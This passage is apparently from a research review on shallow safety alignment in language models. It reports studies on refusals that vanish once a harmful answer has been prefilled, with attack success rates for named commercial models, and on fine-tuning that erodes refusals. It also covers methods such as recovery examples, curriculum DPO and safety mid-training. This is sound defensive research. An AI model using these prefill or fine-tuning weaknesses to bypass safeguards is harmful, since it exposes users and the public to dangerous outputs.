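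Lyu and colleagues base a theorem on this observation. They assume that beyond some position, the base model predicts every token of the sample answer with near certainty. If that holds, and if there are some limits on how quickly the model can change, both supervised training and DPO leave predictions at later positions almost unchanged.

Real text is less predictable than the assumption requires. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, the probabilities that Llama base models gave to the next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 50%. This leaves a training signal of about half the maximum at later positions. Lyu and colleagues say these measurements support a softer version of their assumption, since a refusal can be worded in many ways. Their theorem makes the mechanism clear, but the later signal disappears less completely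 than it implies.

Bach and colleagues propose two other reasons the signal weakens. Later tokens depend on more preceding text, which dilutes the signal from each one. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive signals from many more positions than the weights behind late tokens do.

One experiment tested whether preferences left over from the base model matter by lowering the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful continuations after a bad start fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores for general ability moved by less than two points. So the difference between the two models contains enough information to stop most harmful answers. The test doesn't show that weak training signals created the problem, because the same penalty might work even if something else had left those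 preferences in place.

For training that rewards or penalizes a complete response, there is a more general argument. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the training signal at position $t$ equals a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together:

$$
g_t = \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid x, y_{\le t}],\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)
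$$

Here $H$ is the harm done by the finished response. The first quantity is the expected harm after token $t$, and the second is the change to the model's weights $\theta$ that would make that token more likely. At the first position, "Sure" may lead to an expected harm of 0.9 and "I" to 0.02, so the training signal is strong. Fifty tokens into a set of dangerous instructions, the response may count as harmful whatever comes next. Expected harm then doesn't vary with the next token, so the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing from that position.

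If this is the main cause, adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only give a more accurate estimate of a signal whose true value is zero. The proof applies less directly to plain instruction tuning, where every token of the sample refusal has its own target.

Preference data may have the same weakness even before training. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues report that the features distinguishing a preferred response from a rejected one are often concentrated in the early tokens. A model could therefore satisfy many of these preferences by mainly changing the first words of its responses.

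The position of the change also depends on where the decision to answer or refuse appears in the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to write a short assessment of the request, then a decision, and only then the answer. The divergence between these models and versions without the training is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The first token has no special importance in that format. Ordinary refusals may change most at the beginning simply because that is where the decision normally appears.

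### Does a small dataset make refusals shallow?

Shallow refusals appear even in models trained with far more than a few thousand examples, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that refusals are shallow because developers used too few. Qi and colleagues measured finished chat models from Meta and Google, which they describe as more rigorously aligned than most open models. They give no data counts, but Meta's Llama 2 report describes a pool of about 100,000 safety samples in one of its experiments, as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

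Training on more refusals of the usual kind also doesn't seem to fix the problem. Lyu and colleagues further trained the chat version of Llama 2 on only the plain refusals from Qi and colleagues' safety data. The model still gave harmful responses in more than 75% of tests in which a harmful answer had already begun. Training on examples in which the model recovers from a harmful start can help it refuse even at that point, as the next section explains.

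It is not yet known whether smaller safety sets produce shallower refusals than larger ones, and none of these studies reports a direct test. Such a test would measure how much models such as the seven from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment diverge from the base model at each position in the answer. If small sets cause shallowness, the divergence should extend further into the answer as the number of examples grows.

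The claim that a few examples suffice because only the opening has to change is more plausible than its opposite, but it is also unproven. Kim and Kim's experiment complicates it, because their models learned to turn down almost all plainly harmful requests from 256 responses that gave reasons but contained no stock refusal. A small dataset can evidently work without a fixed phrase such as "I cannot" at the start. The first few tokens may still have mattered, since an answer that opens by explaining that counterfeiting is illegal has already begun to turn the request down.

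Changing its first words is also only part of what a model has to learn. Before it can begin a refusal, it must recognize the request as one to refuse. This may be easy for a plain request for a burglary guide and hard for the same request inside a story or a piece of code, even though the refusal is equally easy to write in both cases. That would explain why the first 2,000 WildJailbreak items brought nearly all the improvement on direct requests, while results on unfamiliar disguises kept improving up to about 40,000 items.

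The training method matters too, even with similar amounts of data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three versions of each of three base models. Two versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, one with plain responses and the other with responses that first reasoned about whether the request was safe. The third used ORPO, a preference-tuning method, on a different set of 11,179 prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, which includes disguised requests, and then the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

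| Base model | Plain responses | With reasoning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Adding reasoning to the same prompts made all three models safer and less prone to over-refusal. It also changed the internal computation. In Llama and Qwen, the signal separating harmful from harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after training on plain responses, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

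This shows that models trained on the same 4,000 safety prompts can end up with quite different refusals. It doesn't show whether the reasoning-trained models would recover better from a bad start, because layers and word positions are different kinds of depth. The preference-tuning results are harder to compare because the data differed.

### What 2026 evaluations found in newer models

Qi and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models released between September 2023 and December 2025. They wrote short passages that imitated the start of a helpful answer to a harmful request, then placed each at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's response.

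The effect of a passage depended heavily on its position. At the end of the prompt, the strongest passages raised the average rate of unsafe responses by 3 to 5 percentage points. At the start of the response, they raised it by 35 points when models reasoned first and by 41 when they answered directly, which is 3.4 times the normal rate. The wording was the same in both positions, so content can't explain the gap. Li, Zhen and colleagues suggest that models have learned to judge what the user writes but to continue what appears in their own response.

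Commercial models gave very uneven results. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses to AdvBench requests.

| Model | Normal request | Harmful answer already begun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8 | 83.9 |

All six models look safe on normal requests, but three fail most of the time once an answer has begun. These results don't cleanly compare how deep the models' refusals go, because some services let a user supply the start of a response, while others may treat the same text as an earlier message and start a new response. Grok's service also returned errors from a separate safety mechanism. GPT-5.2's result may reflect its training, its interface or both.

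Reasoning gave some protection. GPT-OSS-120B produced no unsafe responses to AdvBench when it reasoned before answering, even under the strongest passages, compared with 35.2% when it answered directly. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recover from a harmful start. Ri and colleagues found that thinking rarely changes whether a model refuses, but they tested ordinary requests, where no one had pushed the answer in a harmful direction. On ordinary requests, Li, Zhen and colleagues found that several models were slightly less safe with reasoning turned on, partly because the researchers counted unsafe thoughts as well as unsafe answers.

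*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related ability, recovering from a bad start, by giving models a record in which they appeared to have already begun a misaligned course of action. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing it about 94% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92%, compared with 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. A model's release date predicted the result better than its size. Developers can evidently improve this ability, although these tests concerned a model's own conduct and not answers to harmful requests. The models that changed course seldom mentioned what had gone wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus did so most often, about 48% of the time.

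### Signs of harm deep inside an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that a model that continues a harmful answer still represents the harm internally but doesn't act on it.

They first confirmed that refusals disappear quickly. On AdvBench, most of the models they tested, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, went from refusing nearly every request to refusing fewer than 10% after 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

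They then trained a simple classifier to detect harm from a model's internal activity partway through an answer. It worked poorly when it used the activity at the last word the model had written. It worked far better when the researchers inserted the special marker that chat models use to show where the assistant's turn begins, and read the activity there. At that marker, the classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, and its detection rate stayed near 100% on harmful answers as long as 2,500 tokens.

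Inserting the marker could also bring back the refusal. When the researchers let well-aligned models continue from the marker, they refused more than 95% of the time at most depths. This fits the missing-training-data explanation. Safety examples nearly always place the refusal directly after the marker, so the models may have learned to reconsider a request only at that point.

The classifier's success is weaker evidence about what the models themselves can use. A long harmful answer is easy to recognize from its text, and two safety classifiers that read only the text also caught 91% to almost 100% of these answers when they were 500 tokens long. The information could be present in a model's activity without affecting its decisions. With DeepSeek's distilled model, for example, the classifier detected harm almost perfectly, but the model was less reliable at refusing after the marker.

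Zhang and colleagues' figures for Claude Sonnet 4 also look much worse than Li, Zhen and colleagues' figures for Sonnet 4.5, but the two studies used different methods as well as different models. Zhang and colleagues used long passages from real harmful answers and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so an answer that turned harmless without a refusal phrase counted as a failure. Li, Zhen and colleagues used short statements of intent and asked a judge model whether the response was unsafe.

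*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests why a model might represent harm without refusing. In some model families, refusal appears to depend on one small harm-related feature, separate from the broader representation of right and wrong that the model forms during pretraining. Altering that broader representation in Ai2's OLMo changed the model's moral judgments but barely affected its refusals. Other families behaved differently. One reasoning model abandoned a firm refusal when given an argument that excused the request, and refused a harmless request when given an argument against it.

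## Safety data needed to deepen refusals and to keep them through later training

Ordinary safety examples put the refusal at the start of the answer, so they don't train a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. A few hundred examples of stopping partway can train it to do so. Separately, later training can weaken refusals even when its data contain nothing harmful.

### Teaching a model to stop partway

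Qi and colleagues built each "safety recovery example" from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut off the harmful answer after $k$ tokens and appended the refusal. The result reads like dangerous instructions that break off mid-sentence, followed by "I cannot fulfill your request."

They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 such triples, together with ordinary requests from Alpaca, to minimize

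$$
\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log p(y' \mid x')\big]
$$

The first term makes the refusal more probable after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Only the refusal's tokens count towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful beginning. In half the cases $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's normal behavior, the second term trains it on the Alpaca requests $x'$ with answers $y'$ that it wrote before this training. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

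The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 10 tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| First 20 tokens supplied | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automatically generated attack text, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Automatically generated attack text, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
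| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval's general tasks fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its predictions also moved further from the base model's on the later tokens of harmful answers, so the change reached deeper into those answers.

The gains are most consistent on the tests that most resemble the training data. These tests start the model at most 40 tokens into an answer, well within the 100 tokens used in training, so they don't show whether the model would still recover after several hundred tokens. Automatically generated attack text still worked almost one time in five.

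The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number. Training the same chat model on only the plain refusals from this set, as Lyu and colleagues did, left it vulnerable to harmful beginnings. A small number of examples can therefore train a deeper refusal if they show the right situation.

But Meta had already given this model extensive safety training. It could already recognize and refuse harmful requests, so the new examples only had to teach it to refuse later in an answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 256 examples would be enough for a base model. Qi and colleagues could not add recovery examples to the original training because Meta has not published that pipeline.

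### Changing the order of the data

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used the usual kind of preference data but changed the order in which the model sees it. They took versions of three chat models (8 or 9 billion parameters) that no longer had their built-in refusals and trained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses.

To rank the pairs, they had the starting model answer each request and compared its answer $\hat y$ with the safe response $y^+$ and the unsafe response $y^-$:

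$$
m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})
$$

Here $e$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine measures how similar two texts are. A pair with a high $m$ is easy because the model's own answer is already similar to the safe response. Training starts with the easiest third of the data, then moves to the middle third and the hardest third, gradually adding harder pairs within each. DPO normally limits how far a model moves from a fixed reference model, but this method makes the newly trained model the reference at the start of each new third.

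On three sets of harmful requests, models gave harmful responses an average of 23.5% of the time with standard DPO and 9.9% with the ordered data. When a harmful answer had already begun, the average fell from 45% to 23%. The models still refused almost none of XSTest's harmless requests.

The ordering also reduced the amount of data needed, though the method still used thousands of pairs. The full set had roughly 11,000. With three-quarters of them, the ordered method matched or beat standard DPO on the full set for both models tested. With half, it did better than full-set DPO on Llama but worse on Qwen.

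Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training reduced the log probability of each token in an unsafe response. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, the reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the ordered method, which is 2.7 times as large. Over the whole response it was about three times as large, so the suppression grew by a similar factor throughout and didn't shift towards later tokens. The refusals are deeper in the sense that more resistance remains after a bad start, but the models still continued harmful answers far more often than Llama 2 did after training on recovery examples. That comparison is rough because the models and tests differ.

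### Adding safety before instruction tuning

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on safety data before any instruction tuning. The model first wrote two texts for each of 185,000 harmful and harmless prompts. One was a document that set out the request's goal, relevant facts and possible consequences, and the other was a chain of reasoning that led to an answer. A judge model removed poor examples, which left about 200 million tokens for training.

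The next step was instruction tuning on about 10,000 examples, which in one version included none about safety. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Model size | After safety mid-training | After mid-training and general-only tuning | After general-only tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8.4 | 11.2 | 26.3 |
| 4B | 6.6 | 7.6 | 13.6 |
| 8B | 4.9 | 5.1 | 11.6 |

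Most of the safety therefore survived tuning that contained no safety examples. Mid-training also helped safety survive reinforcement learning. On the 4B model, leaving safety data out of that stage lowered the final safety score by 1.4 points with mid-training and by 13.2 points without it.

The timing seems to matter as well as the data. Attack success on Zhao and colleagues' 4B model was 22.8% when they used the reasoning texts for instruction tuning, but 7.5% when they used the same texts for mid-training. A 4B model trained at an early stage on more data, 1.3 billion tokens from the *Alignment Pretraining* project of Tice and colleagues, still had an attack success rate of 14.5% after general-only tuning, about twice that of the mid-trained model.

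However, the tuning examples followed the same reasoning pattern as the mid-training data, including the consideration of consequences, which may have helped preserve the refusals. Tuning on ordinary short answers would be a harder test.

Mid-training also takes much more safety data than the small experiments used. About a quarter of the prompts were harmful, or roughly 46,000 if that share applies to the whole pool. The researchers chose this share after testing several. When all the prompts were harmful, attack success fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability dropped.

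### Where refusal sits inside the network

If deeper refusals are more robust, spreading refusal over more of the network might also help, so that it doesn't depend on a few parts. Nguyen and colleagues examined this when they compared plain safety responses, responses with reasoning, and preference tuning. They copied the internal activity from one prompt into the model's processing of another and measured how much this shifted the answer towards or away from refusal. They did this for whole layers, attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately).

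The pattern depended on the training method and the model. In Llama, after training on plain responses, the strongest effect came from one attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from one feed-forward block near the end of the network, and preference tuning spread the effect over several such blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the strongest effect under all three methods.

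The Gemma results suggest that spreading refusal widely isn't always better. The two versions with high over-refusal, made with plain training and preference tuning, had refusal distributed evenly across the parts tested. The version trained with reasoning had a much less even distribution and over-refused very little.

The best method also depended on the test. Reasoning had cut harmful compliance on StrongREJECT for all three models, but it did much less on WildJailbreak's disguised requests:

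| Model | Plain responses | With reasoning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

Preference tuning had the lowest rates, but it also used different data. Resampling the prompts also changed the rankings of the parts considerably for two of the three Gemma versions. The internal evidence is therefore too tentative to guide how much safety data a developer should use.

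### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers and their customers often train a finished chat model further on a narrow task. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it instead to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on school mathematics raised it to 3.3%. The same summarization training raised the rate for Google's Gemma 1.1 7B only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the damage depends on the model as well as the task. Tülu 3 similarly lost some refusals during its later training stages. People can also deliberately remove a chat model's refusals by training it further.

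Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, also trained three chat models on seven tasks and found that a learning rate ten times higher damaged safety much more on most tasks. The higher rate usually improved task results too, so a customer could have good reason to choose it without noticing the effect on safety.

Part of the explanation is that the new training changes the first tokens of an answer most, and the refusal depends heavily on them. Qi and colleagues tested this by limiting how far the model could move there. They replaced the usual loss with

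$$
L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability that the chat model gave the token before the new training. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight

$$
w_t = \frac{2}{1+(p/p_{\text{orig}})^{\beta_t}}
$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when $p = p_{\text{orig}}$, so training begins normally. As a token becomes more probable than it was originally, the weight falls, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. The next table shows the $\beta_t$ values used and the weight that remains once a token is ten times as probable as it was originally.

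| Position in the answer | $\beta_t$ | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 2% |
| 6 onwards | 0.1 | 89% |

The model can therefore learn the task almost freely after the fifth token but can't move far before it. On Llama 2, this removed most of the damage:

| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, limited training | Task score before training | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, limited training |
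|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This method needs no safety data. It lowered performance only slightly on the first two tasks, but it removed about a quarter of the improvement in mathematics. It also works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it, so it is more useful to a company that trains models on its customers' data than to one that publishes a model's weights.

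Deeper refusals also held up somewhat better. The Llama 2 model trained on recovery examples lost less safety than the original chat model when trained further on harmless data.

### Mixing safety data into later training

The more common protection is to include safety examples in the new training data. Ideally these would come from the model's original safety training data, but developers rarely publish it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) instead had each chat model generate requests on safety topics and answer them. A safety classifier flagged the unsafe answers, and the researchers replaced them with safe ones.

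They trained four chat models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, with safety data making up 10% of the examples. The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses after training. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets.

| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | Model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | 0.58 |
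| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | 13.68 |

OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data are public. Adding those data gave 0.60%, about the same as the model's own figure.

Almost all the benefit for Llama 3 came from correcting the unsafe answers. Training on the raw generated data reduced harmful responses only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Removing the unsafe answers brought the rate to 4.99%, and correcting them instead brought it to 0.58%. The corrected answers were for requests that the model had answered unsafely, so the method teaches some new refusals as well as preserving old ones.

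After mathematics training, Llama 3 answered roughly 23% of WildJailbreak prompts harmfully without any safety data, 0.86% with a 10% share of safety data, and 8.07% with a 30% share. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data add noise. Another possible reason is that corrected answers ran out. The researchers aimed to make them half of the safety data, but only while enough were available, so they may have been a smaller fraction of the 30% share. The study measured task accuracy and harmful responses but not over-refusal, so some of the drop in harmful answers may have come from the model refusing too much.

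### Why some safety data make a model less safe

Surprisingly, adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe. *DataRx* found the same with safety data at a share of only 1%, or about 70 to 100 examples per task, and compared several ways of choosing these examples. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) for Llama 3 8B over the seven tasks. Without safety data, the rate was 20.2%.

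| How the examples were chosen | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.2 | 7.5 |
| Only refusals, balanced across kinds of harm | 27.9 | 6.0 |
| DataRx score | 13.7 | 4.3 |

The DataRx score looks for requests on which the model most needs correction:

$$
\text{score}(x) = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}})
$$

$R$ measures whether the model's internal activity on a request and response looks more like its activity on refusals or on harmful answers. The score is high when the dataset's response $y_{\text{safe}}$ is a clear refusal and the model's own response $y_{\text{own}}$ is not.

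The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of examples within it. Random examples from Aegis gave a safer model than the best selection from BeaverTails. The researchers blame noisy examples in BeaverTails, and other public datasets have similar problems. When Kumar and colleagues checked PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular set of preference pairs, they found that 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, since the "preferred" label meant only that the other response was worse.

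A simpler test in the same study supports choosing harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. The researchers divided harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests it had answered gave the lower attack success rate on all three models.

Even good safety data helped much less with some tasks than with others. With 1% of random Aegis examples, Llama's rate after mathematics training fell from 31.0% to 5.4%, but after programming training it fell only from 28.5% to 21.8%. Mistral, the least safe model at the start, still averaged 30.0% with the best selection. Over-refusal also generally rose as safety improved.

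### Choosing refusals across many kinds of harm

The middle row of the last table comes from an earlier method. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, sorted the released Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data by whether each request was harmful and whether the response refused it. Not every "safe" example was a refusal. One paired a request for help to "cook something" with a response that agreed. In trials with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests improved safety the most.

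They then added 50 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca pairs. They chose the examples either at random or by taking only refusals, spread evenly across kinds of harm. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, on disguised SALAD-Bench requests. Without safety data, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples | Random | Selected refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
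| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Careful selection helped most with 100 or 150 examples, where it improved results about as much as adding a few dozen random ones. By 1,000 examples, selected and random sets differed by less than one point. Over-refusal rose with the number of examples.

The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness "with only 0.05% additional training data". The results match the 41% figure at 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

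Pham and colleagues' main model appears to be the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training to forget, although they describe the problem as forgetting. Their table is therefore better evidence of how many examples a model needs to learn refusals than of how many it needs to keep them. It also covers the range between 100 and 300 examples, where the original Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment had no mixes. The steepest improvement in the table is between 50 and 250 examples.

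### Restoring refusals with one example

Safety data can also be added after other training has weakened refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained chat models on ordinary tasks and then on a single safety example for ten passes. The example was a request to get past security checks, followed by a short refusal. The table shows the rate of harmful answers when the ordinary task was summarizing dialogues.

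| Model | Original | After task training | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The models kept almost all they had learned about summarizing, with scores falling by at most 0.3 points. The same step also worked on models whose refusals the researchers had deliberately removed. For GPT-4.1, they used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service requires, and harmful answers fell from 12.4% to zero.

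An optimization procedure chose the single example from 256 candidates, so the method takes more work than "one example" suggests. The choice of example mattered in a test on a Llama 2 model without its refusals. Three general examples reduced harmful answers from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, while examples about one particular kind of harm reduced them to between 0.6% and 16.4%.

The models' performance on general knowledge and conversation hardly changed, so they had not started refusing everything. But the study did not include a test of over-refusal such as XSTest, which is a serious omission because training on refusals alone has caused heavy over-refusal elsewhere, including in Xie and colleagues' experiment with ten examples.

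### Why restoring a refusal is easier than creating one

Training a model to summarize dialogues may mainly make it less likely to open with a refusal, while leaving intact its ability to recognize and decline harmful requests. A small amount of safety training can then reverse the change. Mistral and Qwen fit this account. After training on the single safety example, their rates of harmful answers fell back to slightly below the original rates, so they regained their earlier refusals but gained few new ones.

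*Safety at One Shot* also offers an explanation based on gradients. The main gradient directions for a single general safety example overlapped by 75% to 94% with those for the average of all 256. Different refusals apparently push an already aligned model in much the same direction, so one of them can replace the rest. The gradient of one safety example was also concentrated in very few directions, with the 20 strongest accounting for 86% to 95% of its size (measured by squared singular values). This is weak evidence by itself, because the gradient of a weight matrix on one text can't have more independent directions than the text has tokens, and the chosen example is only two short sentences. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes.

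Pham and colleagues found similar results. On their harm scale of 0 to 4, the chat version of Llama 3 scored 1.28 after training with 50 random safety examples, while the base version scored 1.80 even with 100. Earlier safety training therefore seems to lower the harm score more than doubling a small safety set does.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the base model, though. In the single-example experiment, the model was trained only on the safety example in the final stage, while experiments on base models usually mix refusals with thousands of helpful answers, which encourage compliance. A fairer test would give a base model ordinary instruction tuning and then train it on the same single example. If it still answered most harmful requests, that would confirm that the example works by reviving earlier safety training.
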